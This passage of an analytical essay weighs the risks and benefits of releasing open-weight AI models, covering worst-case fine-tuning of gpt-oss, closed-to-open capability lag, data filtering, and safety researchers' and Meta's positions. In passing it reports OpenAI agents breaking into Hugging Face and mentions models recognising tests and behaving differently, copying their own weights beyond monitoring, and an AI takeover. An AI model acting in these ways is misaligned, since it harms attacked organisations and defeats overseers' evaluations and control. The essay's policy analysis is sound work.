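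They also cannot show how much present models would help a beginner. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Results from a model that suggests the wrong DNA fragments are a poor guide to how much a more accurate one would help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people will also get better at using AI. However, the trial was easier than real life in some ways, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. Finding out whether present models help beginners would take another trial.

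### Testing the version an attacker could make

OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. Developers had usually tested open models as released, by counting how often they refused dangerous requests, which shows little about a model that other people will alter. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They used OpenAI's own methods to give gpt-oss extra training in biology and hacking, and kept the resulting versions private.

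They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. On the company's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model. In hacking, it trailed o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

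Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss small, and their evidence seems to support this. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published a method that other developers could copy and a long list of the method's weaknesses. For example, the training sets were small, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The researchers also did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated the risk that gpt-oss adds.

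The choice of o3 is more debatable. By August 2025 it was no longer OpenAI's most worrying model, because in July the company had started treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The researchers also used a version of o3 that does not refuse biology requests, on the assumption that attackers can bypass a closed model's safeguards. If those safeguards mostly work, an attacker gets less from o3 than the comparison implies, and an open release adds more danger.

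Wallace and colleagues themselves also point out a weakness of marginal risk. If every developer compares a new model with the best open model already out, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model without any step looking alarming. Suppose each release scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of three points, but after ten releases the best open model is 30 points above the starting point. The researchers therefore recommend measuring absolute risk as well.

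Later tests suggest that open models have kept getting more capable. An independent safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April 2026, found that the model's knowledge in areas with both peaceful and dangerous uses was similar to that of leading closed models, and that it refused dangerous requests less often. The evaluation did not find it as strong at carrying out cyberattacks on its own. By September, Anthropic was arguing that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 already posed a major cyberattack risk.

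Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and restrictions on powerful open models would help its business. That is a reason to want other testers to repeat its work, though not to assume it is wrong. They can repeat it because anyone can download GLM-5.3's weights, whereas outsiders who doubt a company's report about a closed model usually have to ask that company for access.

### How far open models trail closed ones

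The frontier lag is the time between a closed model reaching some ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates vary with the date and the ability measured. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which put the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 to 12 months, drawing partly on the same work. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4 to 7 months, for cyber skills alone. The lag may well have shrunk, but these estimates don't prove it because they cover different abilities.

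In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, was the first to complete the Institute's simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. If the estimated lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model should be able to do the same between roughly August and November 2026.

Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 came out in September, inside that window. It fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because a model can seriously endanger badly defended systems and still fail at a long, multi-step attack. Running GLM-5.3 through the Institute's simulation would test the forecast directly. The forecast also assumes that cyber skills improve at a fairly steady rate. If Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, open developers may need longer than seven months to match it.

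The same calculation applies to biology. OpenAI began treating a closed model as High in July 2025, so a lag of 6 to 12 months would put open models at that level between January and July 2026. The Kimi K2.5 evaluation falls in the middle of that range. After that evaluation, nobody could safely assume that open models were still well below the High level, although it did not establish that Kimi K2.5 meets OpenAI's definition.

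The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time. If the owner of a closed model finds that the model can break into common software, the owner can tell the software's makers, who have some months to fix the flaws before an open model can find them too. This is one reason the lag matters so much in safety researchers' arguments. A short lag leaves little time to write fixes, and many organisations are slow to install them.

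### Attackers and defenders

Open weights also help people trying to stop attacks, as they did in July 2026, when Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM 5.2, an earlier release from Z.ai. Analyzing an attacker's code looks much like writing it, so a model trained to refuse one will often refuse the other. Defenders who run an open model on their own machines also do not have to send an outside company the details of how somebody broke in.

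The case complicates the view that closed models are the safe option, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack and an open-weight model helped Hugging Face clean up after it. A closed model's owner could weaken this argument for open weights by exempting trusted investigators from its guardrails, but it would have to identify them before they needed help. Still, this is one incident, and criminals can use the same model that helped Hugging Face.

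In cybersecurity, defenders may be able to keep up with attackers. They can search their own software for flaws before attackers do, then repair any they find for every user. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders have better access to their own systems, so they can watch for signs of an attack at machine speed. But defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that is unrepaired.

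Defenders have much less time in biology. Gopal and colleagues call the field "offense-dominant" and give the example of COVID-19, whose variants spread around the world within weeks while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute. Even if open models helped vaccine researchers as much as they helped terrorists, the terrorists could do their damage before a vaccine was ready.

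The usual reply is that defenders can act before an outbreak. If terrorists have a powerful open model, the police and the companies that sell synthetic DNA have it too, and can use it to spot suspicious orders. This would help only if the companies checked their orders, and a co-author of the 2023 study says their screening is inconsistent. Still, the reply suggests that governments might reduce the danger more by controlling materials than by controlling models, and 1a3orn's uranium comparison implies the same.

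Restricting language models would also leave out the specialised AI programs that scientists already use to design proteins and other biological molecules. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most of these programs are open source and lack guardrails. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects biologists to start sending their questions to AI agents that will run such programs for them. If that happens, an open language model could add more risk than a test of its own knowledge would suggest, because it would let people without expertise use tools that now require it.

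The record of actual harm does not settle how much danger releasing weights adds. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and that this should not count as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of the models that existed then, but much weaker evidence about later ones. An event as rare as an engineered pandemic would probably not occur within a few years even if the risk had risen substantially.

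### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Casper and colleagues conclude that the developer of an open model can only hope to make harmful changes to it laborious. Much of the research therefore focuses on what goes into a model in the first place, on the reasoning that nobody can unlock knowledge it never acquired.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. To test whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that was about as good at general tasks but was trained without these reductions. If the filtering had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology, but it was not.

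Other teams have had better results. Casper and colleagues review recent experiments in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, and the filtered models still knew less than unfiltered ones after people tried to train the knowledge back in. Results may differ because some developers filter more thoroughly than others. The effect seems to last when developers remove an entire field of science but not when they remove only a narrow topic, perhaps because a model can infer the missing part from related material. Filtering also does not seem to give a model lasting good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

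Filtering the training data takes extra computing and removes useful knowledge. One method took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model but also threw out many harmless documents. A model that knows little virology is less useful to doctors as well as terrorists. Developers may accept that for a general-purpose assistant, since most of its users never ask about viruses. A filtered model can still read a scientific paper that someone gives it, so filtering hinders beginners who do not know what to look for more than experts who do.

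Supporters of open weights have some reason to like this approach. According to 1a3orn, a later version of the 2023 virus study reported that extra training on virology papers had made no real difference to the altered Llama 2. 1a3orn complained that the researchers gave no evidence for this, but pointed out that if it is true, a model originally trained without virology would be hard to make dangerous later, and so safe to publish.

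It is much less clear that filtering could work for hacking. Attacking a system takes nearly the same knowledge as protecting it, and much of that knowledge is ordinary programming, one of the main things people want models for. A developer who filtered out this knowledge would also have removed what Hugging Face needed in July. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

For cases like this they suggest releasing a model in stages, with limited access through the developer's servers before anyone can download the weights. The developer can then watch how people use the model and cancel the full release if something goes wrong. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 took nine months, longer than the Institute's estimate of the gap between closed and open models in cyber skills.

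## What do AI safety researchers think about releasing weights?

AI safety researchers who have written at length about open weights mostly support conditional release. They tend to think that releasing the models available when they wrote did more good than harm, but that this will change once models become capable enough. They disagree about how capable models must be for that to happen, and about whether to campaign for restrictions.

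These writers may not be typical of the field. There seems to be no large survey of safety researchers' views on open weights, so claims about what "many" of them think rest on statements by named people. The *FAQ* of PauseAI, a protest group that wants governments to halt frontier AI development, cites several surveys of researchers, but those are about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Sam Marks and Beren Millidge, who both argued in 2023 for tolerating open models, thought their view was unusual among their colleagues.

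### Release once defences are ready

Marks (2023), in *Thoughts on open source AI*, borrows a rule from cryptography. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used encryption scheme first warns the people who depend on it, gives them a reasonable time to fix it, and only then publishes the details. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a common method of fingerprinting files, it announced the break and gave everyone 90 days to stop using SHA-1.

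Marks would treat a new open model in the same way. Before the developer could publish it, evaluators would work out what new kinds of serious harm it makes possible. They would need every tool an attacker would have, including the ability to retrain the model and combine it with the best closed ones. They would then report their findings to people who could act on them. If the model wrote phishing emails as well as a human expert, somebody would have to make a reliable phishing detector widely available. If it could guide a beginner through making a new virus, governments might have to shut down the DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders. The developer could release the weights once society could cope with everybody having them. Marks thought a model that could turn rocks and air into a black hole would never pass, but Llama 2 would pass immediately because it enabled no significant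 new harm.

Under this rule, a model can be too dangerous to publish one year and safe a few years later. Marks thinks many safety advocates miss this. They see that some level of ability would be catastrophic if everybody had it today and conclude that open release should stop, without considering how much defences may improve before open models reach that level. He asks whether the weights of GPT-5 would really be a catastrophic risk in 2100, when people are colonising Mars with the help of an aligned superintelligence.

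One commenter replied that the rule would amount to a ban. The commenter argued that nobody can rule out every possible new harm from a model, that most open developers could not afford the tests, and that nobody would have a reason to certify a model as safe. Marks answered that he meant the rule only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That would help small developers, but larger ones would still have to rule out an endless list of harms. Marks had already suggested fining companies that delay strengthening their defences.

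Marks endorses his own proposal only about 50%, mainly because he doubts evaluators would catch everything. A model has far more users than evaluators, and one that is harmless alongside this year's closed models might be dangerous alongside next year's. He also guesses that within a few years models will become dangerous faster than society can adapt, which would make his rule "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". If progress is slower, as many open-source developers expect, the rule would mean testing a model and then releasing it. He sees this as an advantage, since each side would get the policy it wants if its forecast proved right.

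*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that openness is likely to help defenders less with AI than with ordinary software. Publishing software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find the flaws and everyone can install the fix. With AI, according to the report, attackers can strip out a model's safeguards or train it to do new harmful things. Finding a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and money, the fixes are often not straightforward, and nobody can make downstream users install them.

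*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) accepted that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits so far, and that existing models were arguably not yet at the most dangerous level. But it predicted that some models would soon be too risky to publish, "at least initially". It recommended staged release or controlled access for researchers and auditors for these models, with governments enforcing safety measures when the stakes are high. The report has more than 20 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author, now supports open models as a defence against concentrated power. The report had already listed decentralised control among the benefits of openness, so this may not be a reversal.

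Conditional release requires somebody to decide whether a model has met the condition. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain that developers currently decide this for themselves. OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe under its own framework without outside oversight, and within weeks the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The paper proposes common standards that get stricter as models become more capable. For some future models, only verified users with an approved purpose might get the weights. Those models would hardly be open, and Meta's first Llama release shows how easily one approved user can defeat such restrictions by leaking the weights.

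Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards at MIT, focuses more on how developers could release weights safely than on whether they should. In his late 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he says that open models spread power and make much safety research possible, and that any good future with AI may need both. He also points to harm that is already happening. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, has observed that people who make such images with AI prefer open models, which run offline where nobody can check what they produce.

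Casper fits only loosely among the supporters of conditional release, because he names no capability threshold and the full title of his talk calls powerful open models "inevitable". He worries that the available protections are weak. Training a finished model to resist tampering usually protects it for only a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at best. In one project he worked on, removing dangerous biology from the training data did about ten times better.

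The paper by Casper and colleagues on the technical problems of open-weight models has authors from different sides of the debate. They include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns that it could cause human extinction. Seger is also an author, as is Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the study that found incomplete analysis in most earlier warnings about open models. They evidently agree on which technical problems need solving, though sharing a research agenda doesn't commit them to a release policy.

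### Open models as tools for alignment research

The case for open weights as a safety measure comes largely from researchers who need them for their work. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that almost every open release up to then had helped alignment. He expects a solution to come from practical trial and error rather than a theoretical breakthrough, and researchers can't do much of that on a model they can't inspect and modify.

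Millidge estimated that even the largest labs had no more than about 50 people each working on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, for a total of a few hundred at most. Many times more academics and hobbyists could contribute, and he expected their ideas to be more varied because the labs run large team projects and follow one another closely. If publishing new large models had been banned in 2019, he argues, outside researchers would have had BERT, an early Google language model, but not GPT-2 or Llama. Some work would have continued, but he thinks the field would have lost almost all of its recent interpretability research on language models.

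Open models also help people make AI more capable, which could cancel out the benefit to alignment research. Millidge thinks a ban would still hurt alignment research more than capabilities research. Companies can build products on a closed model through its API, and they have a strong financial incentive to improve capabilities whether or not anyone publishes weights. Interpretability researchers need the weights, and their work rarely makes much money.

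He supported open models as long as they stayed a significant distance behind the leading labs. He would change his mind if open developers pushed the frontier forward themselves, or if someone released code for capable agents that could escape their users and survive independently on the internet. He did not consider scams or propaganda reasons to stop, because he expected ordinary law to deal with misuse, as it does with other technologies. He thought only AI agents working against people without human oversight could end humanity.

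Both of his conditions look closer to failing than they did in 2023. Open models may now trail the best closed ones in hacking by only a few months, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. But open developers are still following the labs, and the attack does not show that an agent could keep itself running without help.

Millidge, one of the safety community's main defenders of open models, also considered whether a fairly weak model might be enough for alignment research. He doubted it, but wrote that if everyone could coordinate, the best course would probably be to pause at around the level of GPT-3, learn most of what they could from such models, and then move on slowly. Nobody was doing this, and he blamed the labs' rapid scaling, not open-source developers. The pause he favored was at a lower level than the one the Future of Life Institute requested.

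### Greenblatt's estimate of the cost in lives

By mid-2025 it was harder to argue that current models were harmless. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control, asked what would happen if a developer published the weights of a similarly capable model.

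Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimates that releasing the weights of models that can help people make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Almost all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. He puts COVID's death toll at around 30 million and thinks such open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.3 points or some chance of much worse pandemics. He calls the figure very uncertain. It depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and on whether one widely reported attack would inspire others, as mass shootings have in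 the United States.

At one to ten million dollars per life, the deaths would cost between 100 billion and a trillion dollars a year. Greenblatt doubts that publishing the weights, instead of offering the model as a closed service, would add that much in ordinary economic benefits. If nothing else were at stake, he would consider the release harmful.

But Greenblatt also considers the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the chance of one at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average across possible outcomes, or 1.6 billion of the world's eight billion. An open release that reduced this expected toll by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of the extra deaths from pandemics. He thinks open models probably prevent more deaths this way than they cause, because they help outside safety researchers and show the public what AI can do. He admits that he has not fully justified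 this and that open models also help outsiders make AI more capable.

The estimate reverses the camps' usual positions. Someone who thinks a takeover is nearly impossible ought to oppose the release, because it would bring 100,000 deaths a year and no comparable benefit. Greenblatt thinks the release would probably do more good than harm because he is so worried about a takeover. He says he would probably change his mind if he expected governments and companies to handle the later risks competently.

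Even so, he says his post is not an endorsement of open releases at this level, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He would consider it aggressive for a company to make such a release on its own, and he will not campaign for them. He also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against them, since open weights are popular and the fight would take a lot of effort. He would rather press companies to keep their safety promises, tell the truth about what their models can do, and filter virology out of the training data of open models. He would oppose releasing models that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or that could copy themselves and survive on their own. He thinks a model that could help design new biological weapons would probably be too dangerous to release as well.

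The weakest part of Greenblatt's estimate may be how much open models help safety research. One commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open models. They worked mostly with smaller ones, such as an 8-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's 32-billion-weight QwQ. If small models meet most of researchers' needs, developers could release those and keep the most powerful ones closed, which would preserve much of the benefit at far less risk. Greenblatt agreed that this was uncertain but expected researchers to use bigger models over time. He also wrote that the benefit would shrink a lot if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

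### Opponents of frontier release

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, is one of the best-known safety writers opposed to publishing the weights of the strongest models. In a heading in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), he writes that such models "Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", because anyone can easily remove their restrictions. He expects open models to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos within a year, after which people will have to fix enough software in time or live with the damage. He suggests that researchers could study the insides of powerful models without anyone posting the weights online, as long as nobody repeats Meta's mistake of handing out download links and hoping the weights would not leak.

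But Mowshowitz accepts that people can disagree about how capable a model has to be before it is too dangerous to publish, and concedes that the threshold has turned out higher than he expected. He also thinks someone can believe that very powerful AI is coming and still support open release up to some level of capability. He considers it indefensible to publish the weights of human-level AI. His position on the models of 2023 is therefore closer to Marks's than his heading suggests.

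Holly Elmore, who organised the 2023 protest outside Meta, made the most direct demand for releases to stop. According to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she went on to run PauseAI's American arm. PauseAI instead asks in its FAQ for a ban on more powerful general AI systems until people know how to build provably safe ones and have them under democratic control. The ban would leave almost all existing AI legal, and the demand does not mention open weights. The PauseAI website has pages on cybersecurity, environmental damage and the balance between attackers and defenders, but none with open weights in the title. If PauseAI got its pause, it would hardly need a policy on open frontier models, because new ones would not be trained.

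The written policy of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is milder than his reputation might suggest. In *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (March 2024), its comments to the US Commerce Department's inquiry into open weights, MIRI said that current systems probably could not cause a catastrophe. It also counted the value of outside safety research as "an important consideration in favor of current models being made more open". For later models, it wanted the inquiry to set a precedent that developers would publish weights only if they could be confident of causing no significant harm.

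This would allow release, but on a condition that a strong model could hardly meet. MIRI also told the agency that nobody has a reliable way to rule out dangerous abilities, even in a finished model, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of it. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. MIRI thought the largest companies might eventually learn to stop a powerful AI from copying its own weights somewhere they can't monitor. If the weights were public, smaller or less careful groups would have the model too, and MIRI expected them to fail at this.

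MIRI researchers later proposed a treaty that would make the question of stronger open models largely irrelevant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) outlines an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research while letting people keep using current, safe applications. Scott Alexander observed in Astral Codex Ten that the few safety groups whose proposals conflict with open weights describe the conflict as collateral damage, not a goal.

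Greenblatt disagrees with MIRI about the value of a precedent. Some people want to oppose releases before they are very harmful, to make worse ones easier to stop later. He thinks this would start large fights over a demand that its own advocates only half believe in, for a precedent of doubtful value. He also guesses that large companies and governments would not want to publish really dangerous models anyway. If Anthropic is right that GLM-5.3 already poses a major cyberattack risk, open developers' record since then gives that guess only mixed support.

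### Supporting release now and opposing it later

The idea that AI developers should eventually stop sharing everything dates back to OpenAI's beginnings. In an email that Willison (2024) reproduces, Ilya Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself extremely fast. He argued that in that case, if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe one. But he thought sharing everything was right in the short term and possibly the medium term, because it helped OpenAI to recruit.

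A person with this kind of view is not being inconsistent. Let *c* stand for how capable a model is, *B(c)* for the benefit of publishing its weights, and *R(c)* for the marginal risk, with both in the same unit, such as lives saved or lost in a year. Someone who supports conditional release backs publication as long as

*B(c)* ≥ *R(c)*.

If risk grows faster than benefit as models improve, the same person will support release up to some level of capability and oppose it beyond that.

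People who follow this rule can still disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose Ana and Tom both put the benefit of releasing a model with capability *c* at 10*c*, but Ana puts the risk at *c*² and Tom at 2*c*². Ana supports release until *c* = 10, where her estimates of risk and benefit are equal, and Tom supports it until *c* = 5.

| Capability *c* | Benefit | Risk (Ana) | Risk (Tom) | Ana's view | Tom's view |
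|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 32 | publish | publish |
| 7 | 70 | 49 | 98 | publish | withhold |
| 12 | 120 | 144 | 288 | withhold | withhold |

If open models gain one point every six months, Ana and Tom will agree at first, disagree for two and a half years, and then agree again. Someone who met them during the disagreement might take Ana for an accelerationist and Tom for a campaigner against open source.

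Real disagreements are more complicated than this because the risk doesn't depend only on the model. Marks and Seger both expect *R* to fall as defences improve, so a model past the limit could later come back within it. Andrew Dickson complains in a LessWrong post that forecasts of AI's near future leave out open models. He does not support regulating open-source AI today, but he wants people to look for workable answers before the risks become extreme.

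People also differ over what to do when they can't estimate *R* well. MIRI would have developers withhold a model until they are confident it is safe. Millidge would let releases continue until there is a clear reason to stop. So two people with the same best guess about the risk could still disagree about releasing a model, and more precise measurements would only partly resolve their disagreement.

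### The fear of concentrated power

Some safety advocates fear what people could do with AI as well as what AI could do by itself, and they support open weights as a safeguard against a permanent dictatorship. If only one company or government had very capable AI, it might be able to seize power and keep it. A model that anyone can download makes that harder.

Alexander compares a future with open models to a society of free yeomen, and a future without them to one of corporate serfs. He considers open weights the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. Ben Brooks does not share the safety camp's worries but uses a similar image. His *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that closed models could lead to "digital feudalism", in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on.

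Millidge applies the argument to the safety camp's own plans. Some in the camp hope that a careful developer will build an aligned superintelligence first and use its lead to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. For this to go well, the developer must be able to align the system and must choose values that are good for everyone. He is sceptical about both. He also thinks AI will probably improve too gradually for any one developer to gain such a lead.

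Open weights may not spread power very far, though. The owners of closed models stay months ahead, and the largest open models need hardware that few people have. Alexander objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that anyone with a copy of an advanced AI could use it to start their own frontier lab. It now takes enormous amounts of computing power to improve a model, so people with the weights can use it but can't easily build a better one. This makes open models less dangerous than he once feared, but also less of a check on the companies that own the computers.

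Mowshowitz thinks that open weights could leave people less free. If anyone could run a model capable of mass murder, governments would want to know what everyone was doing with their computers. He expects this would mean surveillance of everybody at best and an authoritarian state at worst, so he argues that withholding the model would preserve more freedom. His argument is plausible for a model that could help kill millions, but much less so for one that mainly helps with fraud, which governments already handle without watching every computer. MIRI also argues that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on members of the public who never agreed to them.

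Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, combines ideas from both camps. In an essay published in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he called his view d/acc, in which the "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralised", among other things. He agrees with accelerationists that technology has mostly been very good for people and that delaying it does serious harm. But he also put the chance that AI ends humanity at around 10%, and he distrusts any plan to put one body in charge of it. He therefore wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. In early 2025 he added that, if weaker measures were not enough, governments should be able to cut the world's large-scale computing power drastically for a year or two, a position incompatible with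 Verdon's.

Buterin's preference for decentralisation favours open weights, but whether his preference for defence does too depends on the danger. Someone who shared both preferences could support publishing a model that finds software flaws, since defenders can use it to repair their own systems, and oppose publishing one that designs viruses, since vaccines and air filters take years to make and install.

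### Alexander's case for staying neutral

Alexander expects open models to stay about six months behind the frontier, and he bases his case for not fighting open weights on this lag. If companies have aligned their closed models by the time open ones become dangerous, people will have six months to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed models. If they haven't, the closed models will become a threat first, and stopping open releases would not remove that threat.

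On criminals and terrorists, he thinks safety advocates should campaign in advance only where waiting for the first sign of disaster would be too late. His reason is that people hate to pay for protection against a disaster that hasn't happened but are eager to act after the first one, as 9/11 and COVID showed. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking with open models, but governments would react long before the internet collapsed. He thinks governments would probably react in time to biological attacks too. The median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person would then kill two, and he expects that to be enough to make governments panic and ban everything.

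An AI takeover passes the test, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. Alexander would therefore save the movement's political effort for preventing one. He adds that safety advocates can still support good policies that happen to restrict open weights, as long as they admit that the policies do so.

The argument is weakest on biology, as Alexander partly acknowledges. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. Suppose that somebody attempts one every two years on average, at random, and that AI takes three years to get from one level to the other. The chance of no attempt in that time, and therefore no warning, is *e*^(−1.5), or about 22%. If AI takes only one year, the chance is about 61%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the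 chance of a warning depends on the speed of progress. Alexander replies that AI would make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, which would make a warning more likely. At two attempts a year, the 61% falls to about 14%. He also expects hacking alone to get people's attention.

Alexander's plan could fail even if there were a warning. Investigators would have to realise that the attacker had used AI, which might not be obvious from an envelope of anthrax. If a government then banned open weights, it could prevent new releases, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded. The plan works only if those models can help someone kill a few people but not a few million. It is more likely to work if models improve slowly or if developers have filtered dangerous biology out of them.

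His theory also assumes that governments will react to a fairly small disaster. Mowshowitz agrees that small disasters will probably come first, but doubts that anyone will take serious action until something catastrophic happens or people get hurt. He thinks the response to the attack on Hugging Face supports this view, while Alexander cites the same attack as an example of people acting only after the event. The attack is a poor test of either view because the attackers were a closed developer's agents and nobody seems to have been physically hurt.

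## What did Meta and Andreessen Horowitz argue, and did they act on it?

Most safety organisations stayed quiet about open weights, but Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned for them. They argued that open models were good for everybody, and both expected to profit from them. Meta is the more useful case for judging sincerity because both its business and its releases changed between 2024 and 2026.

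### Zuckerberg's case for Llama

Mark Zuckerberg made his fullest argument for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he posted on 23 July 2024. Meta released Llama 3.1 the same day, and its largest version had 405 billion weights. Zuckerberg compared AI with operating systems. Linux, which anyone could copy and change, eventually displaced the closed versions of Unix that technology companies sold. Programmers chose Linux at first because it was cheap and they could alter it, and it later became more advanced and secure because so many people worked on it. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way, and predicted that Llama models would lead the industry from 2025.

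The comparison between Llama and Linux is weak because improvements to Llama are harder to share. A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux can send the fix back, and everybody gets it in the next version. A hospital that retrains Llama on its own records gets a better model, but Meta can't easily fold that work into the next Llama. Outsiders contribute techniques and software, while Meta pays to train each new model.

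He argued that developers need control. A company that holds the weights can keep confidential material on its own machines, and no supplier can change the model or raise its price. He also claimed that running the largest Llama cost about half as much as using GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Few people on any side dispute his point about control, and the government order that took Anthropic's newest models offline in 2026 is a good example of what he had in mind.

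On safety, Zuckerberg separated accidents from deliberate misuse. Accidents ranged from bad health advice to the takeover scenarios that safety advocates fear, and he thought open models would be safer here because more people can examine them. For misuse, he proposed a marginal risk test that asks whether a model helps someone do more harm than a quick web search would. He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to invent new harms, but expected governments and large companies to keep them in check because they have far more computing power.

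Outside scrutiny finds flaws, as the attack on Vicuna showed, but it helps less than it does with Linux because many users may never install the fix. The point about computing power is reasonable for hacking, where whoever searches more code finds more flaws. It is much less reassuring for biology, because computing power alone can't vaccinate people.

Zuckerberg also rejected the idea of closing American models to keep them from China. He thought this would fail because the weights fit on a thumb drive, most companies guard them poorly and China is good at espionage. He argued that closing models would give the best AI to a few large companies and America's adversaries, but not to universities and start-ups. But stealing weights is still harder than downloading them, and Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT on Llama without having to steal it. If theft is easy, the obvious remedy is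 better security, which a government could require without taking a position on open models.

### Why Meta could afford to give models away

In the essay, Zuckerberg was unusually frank about Meta's own reasons. Most people use Facebook and Instagram on phones whose software Apple or Google controls, and he complained that Apple's rules and fees had limited what Meta could build. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI* described this as his main motive. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor for AI as well. If many developers built on Llama, Meta could use the many tools and cheap chips designed for it.

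He also explained why openness hurt Meta less than it would hurt OpenAI. He argued that rivals copy advances so quickly that publishing a model gives away only a brief lead, and that because Meta did not sell access to its models, releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

Economists would call AI a complement to Meta's main product, advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter by PPC Land's count. When people use two products together, the seller of one gains if the other becomes cheaper, as a carmaker gains from cheap petrol. Cheaper AI helps Meta write adverts and keep people scrolling, but it hurts companies that sell AI. Meta could therefore weaken OpenAI at little cost to itself while sincerely believing its public argument.

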